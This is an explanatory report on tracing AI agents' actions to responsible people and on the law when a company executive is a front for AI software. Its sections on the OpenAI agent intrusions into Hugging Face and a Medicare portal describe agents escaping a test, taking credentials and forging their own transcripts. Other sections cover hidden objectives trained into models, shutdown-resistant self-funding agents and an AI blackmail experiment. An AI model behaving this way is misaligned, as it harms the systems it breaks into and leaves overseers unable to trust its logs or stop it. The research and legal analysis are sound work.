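The investor could have deleted the line from the broker's files before anyone looked. But software normally resends a model's instructions with every request, so the provider's copy would still contain the line. That copy is therefore the best check on a log that somebody has edited, though it may also be the first record to disappear. Providers often delete business customers' text after about 30 days, while British banks must keep payment records for years. An investigator who spends three months on the bank's records first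 may find that the provider has nothing left.

Access to the records depends on who is asking. Under section 499 of the Companies Act, the auditor can demand the broker's books and explanations from its staff, but can only request information from the haulier and the bank. A claimant in England can seek a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires a firm innocently mixed up in wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer. If the provider is in the United States, the police will usually have to request the records through an international agreement, which takes time.

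Matching the four sets of records is also hard when a company runs many agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an access token, the credential that lets software use a service, can't link an agent's activity at the bank to its activity at the haulier, or a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Internet addresses may not identify individual agents either.

### Identifiers for AI agents

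*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly a single chat session, much as each aircraft has a tail number that leads to its maintenance history. An ID for the model alone would not be enough, because the same model can behave well in one session and badly in another if a user gives it different instructions or an attacker hijacks it.

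The ID consists of a unique string, which combines a code for the system with a code for the instance, and a set of attributes. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three attributes: the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the last of these with scam phone calls. A user's agent creates sub-agents, perhaps with several different providers, and each one makes calls. The telephone company stores the sub-agent's ID with the record of each call. When victims complain, the police get a warrant for the providers' logs and trace the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might manage this with internet addresses alone, so the IDs would mainly save time.

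In the freight broker case, IDs would let the investigator match the email to the payment without relying on times and amounts. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most useful where agents move large sums or contact people, and they mention platforms for hiring workers. With IDs, a site such as RentAHuman could record which agent hired whom.

An ID is only useful if it is genuine. Somebody could alter it in transit, forge a new one, or attach another agent's ID to their own agent. Digital signatures and similar tools can deal with much of this, but the recipient still has to trust whoever issued the ID. A user can also break the link between two instances by copying text from one to the other by hand. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too much on IDs could lead to false accusations, and they say investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive.

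A larger gap is that an agent run on a user's own or rented computers has no provider to issue an ID, and anyone who wanted to hide would choose that arrangement. Services could respond by restricting agents that have no ID, but an agent with a human front doesn't need to present itself as an agent. If the planning system used the chief executive's own login, the bank would see an ordinary customer and have no reason to ask for an ID. IDs therefore seem likely to help most with agents that nobody is trying to hide.

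Adoption of identity schemes for AI agents is still patchy. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025) described them as at an early stage and said it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but not which one. In October 2025, Visa launched a protocol that lets approved shopping agents sign their requests to merchants. On the Ethereum blockchain, a standard called ERC-8004 gives agents an identity and a reputation that they can carry between services. Both schemes are voluntary, and each covers only part of what an agent does.

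Some designs avoid a central issuer. In *NostrAgent* (2026), an operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys without needing anyone's permission, then signs a statement delegating certain powers to an agent. The agent can pass a narrower set of powers to another agent, and anybody can check the whole chain of delegations. The operator can revoke the delegation at any time. This would prove that two agents' powers come from the same key, but not who holds the key.

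### Agents that no single party can stop

The bank and the model provider are both subject to the courts. In *Sovereign Agents* (2026), Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong examine agents that need neither a bank nor a model provider. They argue that an agent can keep acting and controlling its money because the infrastructure it runs on gives nobody a way to override it, and that responsibility then spreads among so many parties that ordinary oversight stops working.

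*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes how people build such an agent. It runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The agent generates its own keys there, so nobody else, including the person who deployed it, can sign in its place. It pays in cryptocurrency for computing power from a network of machines, and *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) says it can do this without an account or any company's consent.

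Both papers rely on the same live example, Spore.fun, launched in 2024. Its agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue digital tokens to pay their running costs, and create successor agents. Some die out when they run out of money.

An investigator would find no bank file and no customer account with a model provider. But payments on a public blockchain are visible to everyone, and *Agent Inheritance Protocol* says that people deploy these agents to earn money. The deployer sets the objective and takes the surplus. To exchange it for pounds, he will probably have to use a business that checks its customers' identity. The investigator could therefore identify and interview a man who launched the agent and profits from it, but who truthfully says that he can't turn it off. If the deployer has died, as both papers imagine, there is nobody to interview.

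It is unclear how much this matters now. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sets out four levels of independence. At level 1 an agent depends on a human sponsor's accounts, and the sponsor can stop it by cancelling them. At level 2 it covers its own costs but still relies on one hosting provider. At level 3 it survives by copying itself, and at level 4 it also modifies itself as conditions change. The freight broker's planning system is clearly at level 1. Spore.fun's agents have gone further, but their business exists entirely online. A company that moves goods by lorry needs hauliers, who want to be paid in pounds, and customers, who want somebody they can sue if something goes wrong.

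The sealed processors also have weaknesses. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from the processors if the attacker has physical access to the machine. When an AI system is said to be unstoppable, it may often be because nobody has yet had a strong enough reason to try to stop it.

### How long attribution took in two cases

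Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long attribution takes when the company responsible cooperates. Both involved agents that OpenAI was training or testing, and nobody had told them to break into anything.

In July, some of these agents got out of a cyber-security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data.

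OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the two companies found the connection. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity inside its research systems, but OpenAI did not at first connect this activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

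Each company had half of the evidence, and once they compared it, they took a day to find the match. They could have found it sooner, because OpenAI's staff had traced unusual network activity to the same test on 27 June and decided they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights that delay, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

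Working out what the agents had done took much longer. On 27 July Hugging Face published a reconstruction of 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Three days later it had to correct part of the account. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that the maintainers of the test had played no part in OpenAI's use of it. An unknown third party had posted software that the agents used, and had labelled it with the name of another test. Because people can choose the names that appear in logs, a name alone does not establish who was responsible.

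METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

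METR also found from the transcripts that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The Decoder had reported in July that they did it to steal the test's solutions.

OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential, so it could not be used to tell them apart. To check how complete its transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agent that had written each one. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so METR had to estimate the times. A single transcript could be far too long for a person to read, so METR delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

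About 7% of the transcripts were false in places. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make the transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. METR found only small tests of this but can't rule out that it missed better forgeries. In the freight broker's case, an investigator therefore shouldn't rely on a log that the planning system can alter.

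METR's independence had limits. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR could not question the main model involved, and it admits that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions and says the removed material was not important to them unless the report notes otherwise.

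The other case went far more slowly. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody in the Australian government noticed. OpenAI found the access only when it reviewed old training and test runs after the Hugging Face affair, and had written it up internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents released to parliament.

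OpenAI reported its agent's Medicare breach to the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws. The agency that runs Medicare opened the email about 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber-security officials nine days after the email was sent. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister complained about the delay and wanted to know why government systems had missed the intrusion.

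| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion began | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim noticed by itself | By 16 July | No |
| OpenAI identified its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned who was responsible | 21 July | 24 September |
| Days from intrusion to telling the victim | 9 | 83 |

About 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI had documented the intrusion, and another 29 before it told the victim. The victim had no evidence to compare with OpenAI's, so attribution in the Medicare case depended on OpenAI choosing to investigate and then to disclose what it found. OpenAI's first account was also wrong in at least one respect. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among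 the things the model retrieved. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the statement, in which OpenAI also apologised.

Nine days is probably close to the best anyone can expect at present, because OpenAI kept full transcripts and had a strong incentive to settle the matter once the connection was clear. A freight broker would have less detailed logs, and an investor secretly controlling its software would have a motive to delete them. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst of them to outside investigators, but that would not cover a company that merely uses somebody else's model.

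### Humans posing as AI agents

Sometimes an action that appears to be an AI agent's own traces back to a person, as the dismissal at Andon Market did. People who want publicity can also gain from having their actions credited to the software.

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, was the largest test so far. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, though humans could watch. Within days, agents seemed to be founding religions and discussing how to talk without humans listening, and screenshots of the posts spread widely.

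In February the security company Wiz reported that Moltbook had left its database open. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each. Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system, and a person could post as one with a simple command. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute investigated three of the most popular screenshots about secret communication. Two led to accounts whose human owners were marketing messaging apps for AI agents, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

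In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous accounts from those prompted by people. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. A person prompting the agent disrupts that pattern. Li traced six viral episodes to the accounts that began them, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. Three had the irregular pattern of human involvement, one was mixed, and two had posted too little to judge.

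This shows that some people posed as agents and that the most famous episodes are poor evidence of what agents do by themselves. Humans didn't necessarily write most of Moltbook, though. If an agent posts at irregular times, somebody probably prompted it, but the timing doesn't show what they told it to do. A patient impostor could also post on a timer to look like an agent.

The same idea could help at the freight broker. If the planning system's choices change shortly after one investor logs in, or if it never favours his haulier while he is on holiday, the investigator should ask what he does when he logs in.

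### Searching the model for a hidden objective

An investor might leave no instructions to find. He could instead have the planning system's model trained on examples that favour his haulier. The preference would then be part of the model itself, and its logs would show nothing suspicious. The model would have a secret loyalty, which is a concealed disposition to serve someone other than its apparent owner.

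In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and tested whether auditors could find it. Developers often train AI systems with a reward model, a program that scores their answers. The researchers made up 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and taught the language model about them through invented documents. They then trained it to exploit most of the flaws, but held a few back. It exploited those too, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores and not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

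Four teams who didn't know the objective then had three days to find it. Three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

The fourth team failed with the same access that an ordinary customer has. This is only one failure, and a luckier team might have succeeded. If the freight broker rents its model, its auditor can ask the planning system as many questions as she likes and may still miss the loyalty. The provider could look inside the model or let someone else do so, but that helps little if the provider is the suspect.

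Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Both rates are well below that of the human teams, though an agent can repeat the search cheaply.

*AuditBench* (2026) extends the work to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties to particular countries. Asking directly did not reveal the behaviour in any of them. An AI agent searching for the behaviours had more success with models trained on documents than with those trained on example conversations, and less success when the models had been trained harder not to reveal them. The agent did best with tools that only let it question the model, so access to the model's internals may matter less than the 2025 experiment suggested. Someone hiding a real loyalty would presumably choose the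 training method that makes it hardest to detect.

The teams in the 2025 experiment also knew there was something to find. An investigator at the freight broker wouldn't know whether there was, and could easily mistake an ordinary quirk for a loyalty. For example, a model may choose one haulier more often because that haulier was reliable in the data it learned from.

Even a confirmed loyalty would show who benefits but not who arranged it. The haulier might know nothing about it, and a competitor could have planted the preference to embarrass him. To find the person responsible, the investigator would need records of who supplied the training examples and who paid for the training. Whoever ran the training has those records.

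## Who is legally responsible when the executive is a front

Suppose the investigators establish that the freight broker's chief executive was a front, and by then the twelve-month contract has cost the firm £1 million. The firm, or its liquidator if it has failed, will want to recover the money, and the police may want to prosecute someone. The chief executive is the easiest person to find, and she has few legal defences.

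### The executive who only signed

Section 173 of the UK's Companies Act requires directors to exercise independent judgement. Section 174 requires the care, skill and diligence reasonably expected of someone doing the same job. Neither section makes an exception for directors who lend their names for a fee.

The Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from the Bahamas, applied similar duties to a nominee there in *Central Bank of Ecuador and others v Conticorp SA and others* (2015). Mr Taylor, the sole director of an investment fund, exchanged assets with a face value of more than $190 million for securities that proved worthless, on the instructions of the people who controlled the fund. He received $2,500 a year and made no enquiries, according to Clarity in Corporate Law's *Directors' responsibilities in sharp relief* (2015). The court held that he had breached his duty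 in all three transactions because he never considered for himself whether they were good for the fund. vLex's *Central Bank Of Ecuador And Others v Conticorp SA And Others* quotes the principle that a nominee may not surrender his discretion, "however paltry the amount he may be paid".

Not knowing that an AI was in control is therefore a weak defence. If the freight broker's chief executive obeyed emails she believed came from a major investor, she was probably in breach even if she had no reason to suspect an AI agent, because a director may not simply obey an investor either. A court can excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably, which might help her if she checked the price and a forged market report fooled her, but would help her much less if she checked nothing.

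An executive who defers to the planning system out of habit is solely responsible for the result. Directors may delegate work, but they must supervise it, as English courts told the directors of Barings, a bank that one badly supervised trader ruined in 1995. There seems to be no reason to expect less supervision of software. But section 173 allows directors to act as the company's constitution authorises, so a firm that wanted to be open about how it is managed could write the planning system's role into its constitution.

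A front may also have a defence if she followed the owner's wishes. RPC's *Hidden owners, ostensible authority and the Duomatic principle* (2020) describes a later Privy Council case about a British Virgin Islands company with a hidden owner. The company's director had followed the instructions of an agent who appeared to speak for that owner, and the court found no breach of the duty of care. A nominee whose company had a single owner might use the same argument if the owner had told her to take orders from an AI agent. The freight broker has five investors, so its chief executive could not treat one investor's wishes as everyone's.

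Delaware law is more forgiving of directors. Its courts do impose a duty of oversight, for which *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the two main cases, *Caremark* (1996) and *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). In *Marchand*, an ice cream maker's products caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The court let a shareholder sue because the board had allegedly made no effort to set up a system to monitor food safety. A board that received no reports on what its software was doing might face a similar claim if the software broke the law. But the claimant must show bad faith, and Delaware judges seldom hold directors liable for a bad bargain. A director who passively approved an expensive freight contract would probably be safer in Delaware than in London.

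### Reaching whoever gave the instructions

The planning system isn't a person, so the firm can't pursue it as a shadow director. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) states that AI systems are legal objects everywhere the law has ruled on the question. When an object causes harm, a court normally looks for a person who is legally responsible for it. At the freight broker, that person could be an investor who steered the system, the vendor that supplied it, the developer of the underlying model, or the firm itself.

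Witney observes that it is quite hard to become a shadow director, and the investor may not qualify. English courts have generally asked whether at least a governing majority of the board habitually obeyed the alleged shadow director. The chief executive is only one of three directors, and she thought she was following software. The text of section 251 of the *Companies Act 2006* does not require directors to know whose instructions they are following, but no court appears to have ruled on instructions that reach them through an AI system.

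A claim for dishonest assistance would probably work better. In the Bahamian case, the Privy Council held the people who had instructed Mr Taylor liable for $190.7 million because they had dishonestly procured and assisted his breaches. It asked whether they could honestly have believed that the fund was getting fair value. This claim doesn't require a habit of obedience, so one contract is enough. It can also succeed even if the director was honest. If the investor told the planning system to favour his own haulier at a price he knew was bad for the firm, he could be liable for the firm's whole loss.

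If no investor interfered, the firm could try to recover its loss from the vendor, though their contract probably limits what the vendor must pay. British product liability law covers injury and damage to private property, so it would not cover a loss on a freight contract. Recovering the loss from the model's developer would be even harder, because the developer may have no contract with the firm, and English courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses that one party carelessly causes a stranger.

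American courts are considering when suppliers are legally responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that in 2024 a federal court in California let a claim proceed on the basis that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers using it. The paper also reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. That case concerns OpenAI's own testing, so even a win for California might not settle a developer's responsibility when a customer's AI agent misbehaves.

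Outsiders will usually pursue the company that used the software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The haulier could likewise hold the freight broker to a contract that the planning system negotiated, particularly since the chief executive signed it.

If the freight broker can't pay, its creditors may ask a court to disregard its separate legal personality, or "pierce the corporate veil", and make the investors pay. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), the UK Supreme Court limited this to the very few cases in which someone deliberately uses a company they control to evade a legal obligation they already have. The freight broker is an ordinary business that existed before the fraud, so its investors would almost certainly keep their limited liability. A court can still establish who secretly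 controlled the company, because that doesn't require disregarding its separate personality.

American courts are somewhat more willing to pierce the veil, especially when an owner mixes his money with the company's or leaves it with too little to pay its debts. A founder who gave software an empty LLC and collected the profits would be a good target. (The liability shield in Delaware's 2026 draft raises the same issue for companies that AI agents manage openly.)

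### Who gives the bribe if software pays it?

Under section 1 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a person commits an offence by giving someone an advantage, directly or through somebody else, intending it to induce improper conduct at work. An investor who told the planning system to pay the chief executive for her signature would therefore be guilty.

If the planning system paid her on its own initiative, there may be nobody to convict of giving the bribe, because the system isn't a person and the investor who told it to "get the contract signed" did not necessarily intend a bribe. Knowing there was some risk of one is not enough under section 1. A prosecutor could try to prove intent from his later behaviour, for example if he saw the payments in the accounts and let them continue.

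The chief executive could still be prosecuted. Section 2 of the Bribery Act 2010 makes it an offence to accept an advantage while intending to do one's job improperly in return, and its wording does not require the giver to be guilty of an offence. The freight broker could also claim the money from her. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that a bribe belongs to the principal whose agent took it, so a £69,000 payment would be the firm's property whoever or whatever had sent it.

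The best-known American bribery statute, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, covers payments to foreign officials, so it would not apply to a private freight broker. Many states have commercial bribery laws, but their wording varies. New York's offence of receiving a commercial bribe refers to a benefit "from another person", so an executive whose money came from software could argue that it did not apply. Prosecutors would probably reply that the money came from a person's account. They could also consider federal fraud charges, which cover executives who secretly take money to betray their employers.

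### When the company is guilty too

Since 29 June 2026, section 250 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act has made a company guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains that the rule covers companies of every size and that good compliance procedures are no defence. The company can be guilty even when it is the victim. If the freight broker's chief executive took a bribe to sign the contract, the firm could in theory be convicted of taking the bribe that ruined it, though prosecutors might well decide that such a case is not in the public interest.

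The rule could be harder to apply to a complete front. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, or in deciding how it is run. The test depends on actual influence, so a nominee who never decided anything could argue that she was not a senior manager. The planning system could not count as one in her place, because the official notes to the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, where the definition first appeared, say that a senior manager is "an individual". The nominee's argument might fail, because the notes also say that directors would normally count. But no prosecutor had brought a case under the earlier version of the rule by July 2026, so the limits of the definition are untested.

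Three other offences cover organisations that fail to prevent bribery, tax evasion or fraud. All three apply to acts by an "associated person", which Latham & Watkins' *UK government publishes guidance on failure to prevent fraud offence* (2024) defines as any person who performs services for the organisation. If the haulier's sales manager bribed the chief executive to win the contract, the haulier would be guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

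The fraud offence covers only large organisations, which meet two of three thresholds: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. The freight broker has 40 employees, so the offence would cover it only if it exceeded both financial thresholds. A prosecutor must also prove that an associated person committed the fraud, as WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) emphasises. According to guidance for financial firms, summarised in Mondaq's *Financial services firms take note*, an AI system's actions would not ordinarily amount to fraud unless somebody had deliberately programmed it to defraud.

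These offences were meant to stop companies from profiting from bribery they chose to ignore, but they may fail when software does the bribing. Suppose the haulier's AI sales agent bribes the chief executive without any human at the haulier knowing. The haulier gets the contract, but no "person" has given a bribe, so nobody will ask whether the haulier's procedures were adequate.

| Who arranged the payment | Who gave the bribe | Who took it | Companies that may be guilty |
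|---|---|---|---|
| The haulier's sales manager | The sales manager | The chief executive | The haulier and the freight broker |
| An investor, through the planning system | The investor | The chief executive | The freight broker |
| An AI agent on its own initiative | Apparently nobody | The chief executive | The freight broker |

A company is in a weaker legal position when a human approves what the software has written. WilmerHale gives the example of a finance director who approves an AI-drafted announcement that a project has become a profitable contract, knowing that nobody has signed it and hoping to blame the system if anyone complains. The authorities would ask what he knew when he approved the announcement, and it would be largely irrelevant that software wrote it. Even someone who knew only that the text might be misleading could be guilty if he acted dishonestly, and the company's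 saved prompts could help prove it.

### Signing under threat

A chief executive who signed because of a threat might plead duress. In England, she must reasonably have believed that she or someone close to her faced death or serious injury, and that she had no safe way out, such as going to the police. A threat to reveal an affair would not be enough. In *R v Valderrama-Vega* (1985), a cocaine smuggler said that criminals had threatened to kill him and to disclose his homosexuality, and that he was also short of money. The Court of Appeal held that only the threat of death or injury could support the defence, although it did not have to be his only reason for acting. American law also generally requires a threat of physical force.

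If the director of a freight broker lied to its bank because an AI agent had threatened to expose her, as in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, she would probably be guilty of fraud. The threat could reduce her sentence or persuade prosecutors not to charge her. If the threat only led her to sign a bad contract, she may have committed no crime, but she would still have breached her duties as a director.

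Contract law recognises a wider range of threats, including some threats of exposure. But if the haulier didn't know about the threat, the firm probably couldn't use it to cancel the contract. Blackmail, like bribery, requires a person to commit it, so if an agent made the threat unprompted, the victim might be the only person who could be convicted of any offence.

### When nobody has a guilty mind

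In a bribery case the executive is guilty, but Krook is concerned with crimes for which nobody is guilty. Krook calls this a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. In Krook's example, a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and it hires people online to help run an illegal pyramid scheme. The user never intended a crime, and the workers may not know they are taking part in one.

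English law lets prosecutors convict someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime. In the old case of *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the man of murder, while his wife was innocent. But if an AI agent uses an innocent person on its own initiative, this rule leaves prosecutors with nobody to convict.

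The same could happen at the freight broker. Suppose the firm needs a loan to keep trading, so the planning system forges a customer's order. The chief executive reasonably believes the order is genuine and presents it to the bank. The bank loses its money, but no human has committed fraud.

Krook considers the liability of four parties (the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker) in five scenarios. Of the 20 results, one is clear liability, for a user who sets out to commit a crime. Ten depend on what someone knew or intended, or on negligence, and in nine the party is not liable. Five of those nine are for the AI agent, which can't be liable under present law, so the count makes the gap in liability look larger than it is. The hired worker could be liable in every scenario if he knew enough.

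The gap is wider than Krook suggests in one respect, because he relies on a rule that the UK Supreme Court abandoned in *R v Jogee* (2016). Under that rule, someone who joined a crime was also responsible for a further crime they foresaw as possible. Foresight is now only evidence of intent, so a user who asked an agent to commit a small fraud, and realised that it might commit a larger one, would not automatically be guilty of both.

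Krook proposes several changes:

- Users would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for commonly known risks. One model is the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does.
- Deliberately bypassing an AI model's safety measures would be a crime. Krook admits that this could catch researchers with good motives.
- Developers would be strictly liable for risks to society as a whole. Courts could also infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as the High Court of Australia did in 2024.
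- Hired workers would have to take reasonable care when an AI agent asked for something suspicious, such as accepting a huge transfer of money.

He rejects punishing the AI agent, because its user could start a new session. The Australian approach seems most useful for the haulier's AI sales agent. If the haulier let the agent spend money freely and rewarded it only for winning contracts, a court could attribute the resulting bribe to the haulier's own system. Strict liability for hired workers is harder to defend, since the worker is usually the poorest person involved and knows the least.

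There is also a good case that existing law is enough. It already holds people responsible for the objects they own or sell, and Alexander and colleagues think this may be enough to manage today's difficult liability cases, although they expect worse problems later. A claimant does not have to show that the defendant foresaw exactly what the software would do. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough, and that companies deploying agents already know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. On this view, the bank could sue the freight broker for negligence even though nobody had committed fraud. Criminal law usually does not punish people who neither intended a harm nor caused it recklessly, and most people think that is fair.

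For the freight broker, this reply is mostly right. The firm is identifiable, it chose to use the software, and somebody can sue it. The reply is weaker when the company has no assets or its founder has left, because a judgment against it would be worth nothing. The reply also lets the haulier benefit from bribes that its software pays, provided its managers don't find out. Companies would then have a reason not to check what their software does, and the offence of failing to prevent bribery was supposed to remove that reason.

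### Tying every action to a person

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that an independent registry record each AI system as a legal object belonging to one or more identified legal persons. A machine-readable legal document would set out what the system may do. Other software would check each action against the document as it happens and keep a record, and the responsible person could withdraw the system's authority. The proposal wouldn't give the AI system legal personality.

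If the haulier's AI sales agent tried to send the chief executive £69,000, the check might block the payment, and if it didn't, the record would at least identify who was accountable for it. The paper also argues that strict liability without such a system would discourage companies from using AI agents, because they could not practically manage or insure the risk. Krook's proposals might therefore work better alongside a registry than on their own.

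A registry alone would not fix the bribery offence, because naming the person responsible for an agent doesn't prove that he intended a bribe. Parliament would still have to decide whether the haulier should answer for its agent's payments as it does for its sales manager's. The paper also lists participants who stay outside the system as a limitation, although organisations could refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

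The registered person could also be a front. A company is a legal person, so the freight broker could register the planning system in its own name, and the chief executive would probably sign the form.

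## Registering AI-run companies openly, or forbidding them

A registry that accepts a human front's signature does not remove the front. Lawmakers can address the problem more directly by giving AI-run companies their own legal form, so that nobody has to pretend to be in charge, or by forbidding AI systems to hold legal rights or company offices. Delaware is considering the first option. Idaho and Utah have gone a small way towards the second, and an Ohio legislator has proposed going much further.

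### Joining Delaware's trial

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a draft bill dated 2 June, with no sponsor or number. Its proposed Chapter 80 would create a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which officials could exempt a business from some state rules. Its proposed Chapter 81 would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a company that an AI agent manages and a single "member" owns. During the trial, nobody could form an AIC without the state's permission.

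Suppose the freight broker's five investors want the planning system to run an American branch, and want to be open about it. They can't apply as individuals, because the trial admits only companies and other entities organised in Delaware, and they can't own the AIC jointly, because it may have only one member. So they set up a Delaware holding company to apply. Its application must

- describe the business and the risks to customers and the public;
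- list every state rule from which it wants an exemption;
- explain how it would wind the business down, including in an emergency;
- prove that both it and the AIC have enough capital;
- swear that it has the "technical and operational ability to terminate" the AI agent when the test ends, or sooner if officials order it.

A committee with ten voting members decides, normally within 30 days. The Secretary of State chairs it, and the other voting members include the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. If an exemption concerns another agency's rule, that agency can refuse it.

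The oath would exclude the self-funding agents that even their creators can't switch off. But the draft doesn't require anyone to demonstrate a shutdown. An engineer could truthfully swear that he can stop the planning system on the company's server and not know that a copy is running elsewhere. The committee may add its own requirements, so it could insist on a supervised shutdown before admitting a company.

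### Logs, disclosure and suspension

Once admitted, the holding company files a short public certificate. It names the AIC, its owner and its purpose, and states that an AI agent manages the business. The AIC's name must include "AIC" or the full phrase. The AIC also needs a registered agent, a firm that accepts court papers on its behalf. The firm must have a staffed office in Delaware and more than 50 clients that are not AICs.

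The planning system could then agree a contract with a haulier in the AIC's name without needing a human to sign it. The owner would still have to sign most filings with the state, and only the owner could start a lawsuit in the AIC's name. If the AIC lost its AI agent, it would have 30 days to appoint another, and the owner would have to run the business until it did.

The AI agent and the owner must each keep a signed record of every action they take. The owner's log could be more useful for finding a human behind the machine. If one investor used the holding company to tell the planning system to favour his own haulier, that log should include the instruction, though he could leave it out. The company must keep its records for two years after the trial and show them to officials on request, but the draft doesn't require an outsider to hold a copy. OpenAI's agents found a way to falsify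 their own transcripts, so a log kept only by the company and its AI agent is weak evidence against either of them.

Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must disclose who owns it, its registration number, its liability protections, and when the test will end. It must also explain how to complain and state that Delaware does not endorse the business. It does not have to state outright that software is in charge, though the initials in its name should make that clear. The AIC may test its business only with other organisations. A haulage company could accept a load from the American branch, but a self-employed driver without a company could not.

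The Secretary of State, or a person she chooses, administers the trial. The administrator could suspend the company immediately and order its dissolution if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it had, for example, broken the law, strayed outside its approved purpose or acted against the interests of Delaware's residents. The company could appeal to the committee, but it could not appeal the committee's decision to a court. No one could appeal the committee's decision to admit or reject an applicant.

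Outsiders would also see very little of the evidence, because applications, reports and other records that the officials collect would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Quinn treats this as the plan's big transparency question. Officials could share the records with other regulators, and a grand jury could subpoena them. The haulier could look up the AIC's owner and purpose, but not what the owner had told the committee about the risks. The trial would last 30 months, with up to 24 months for each test, and a final report would follow.

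### Who pays when the agent causes harm

An AIC's debts would be its own, as with an ordinary LLC. Someone harmed by an ordinary company can still argue that it was merely its owner's instrument, so the owner should pay. The draft would protect an AIC's owner from that argument if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time.

To qualify, the AIC must be able to keep trading, pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of business. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities plus a minimum sum, and it must hold at least that sum in cash or investments it can quickly turn into cash. The Secretary of State will set the minimum. If the minimum were $100,000 and the freight broker's American branch owed hauliers $400,000, the branch would need assets of more than $500,000, including at least $100,000 in cash or such investments.

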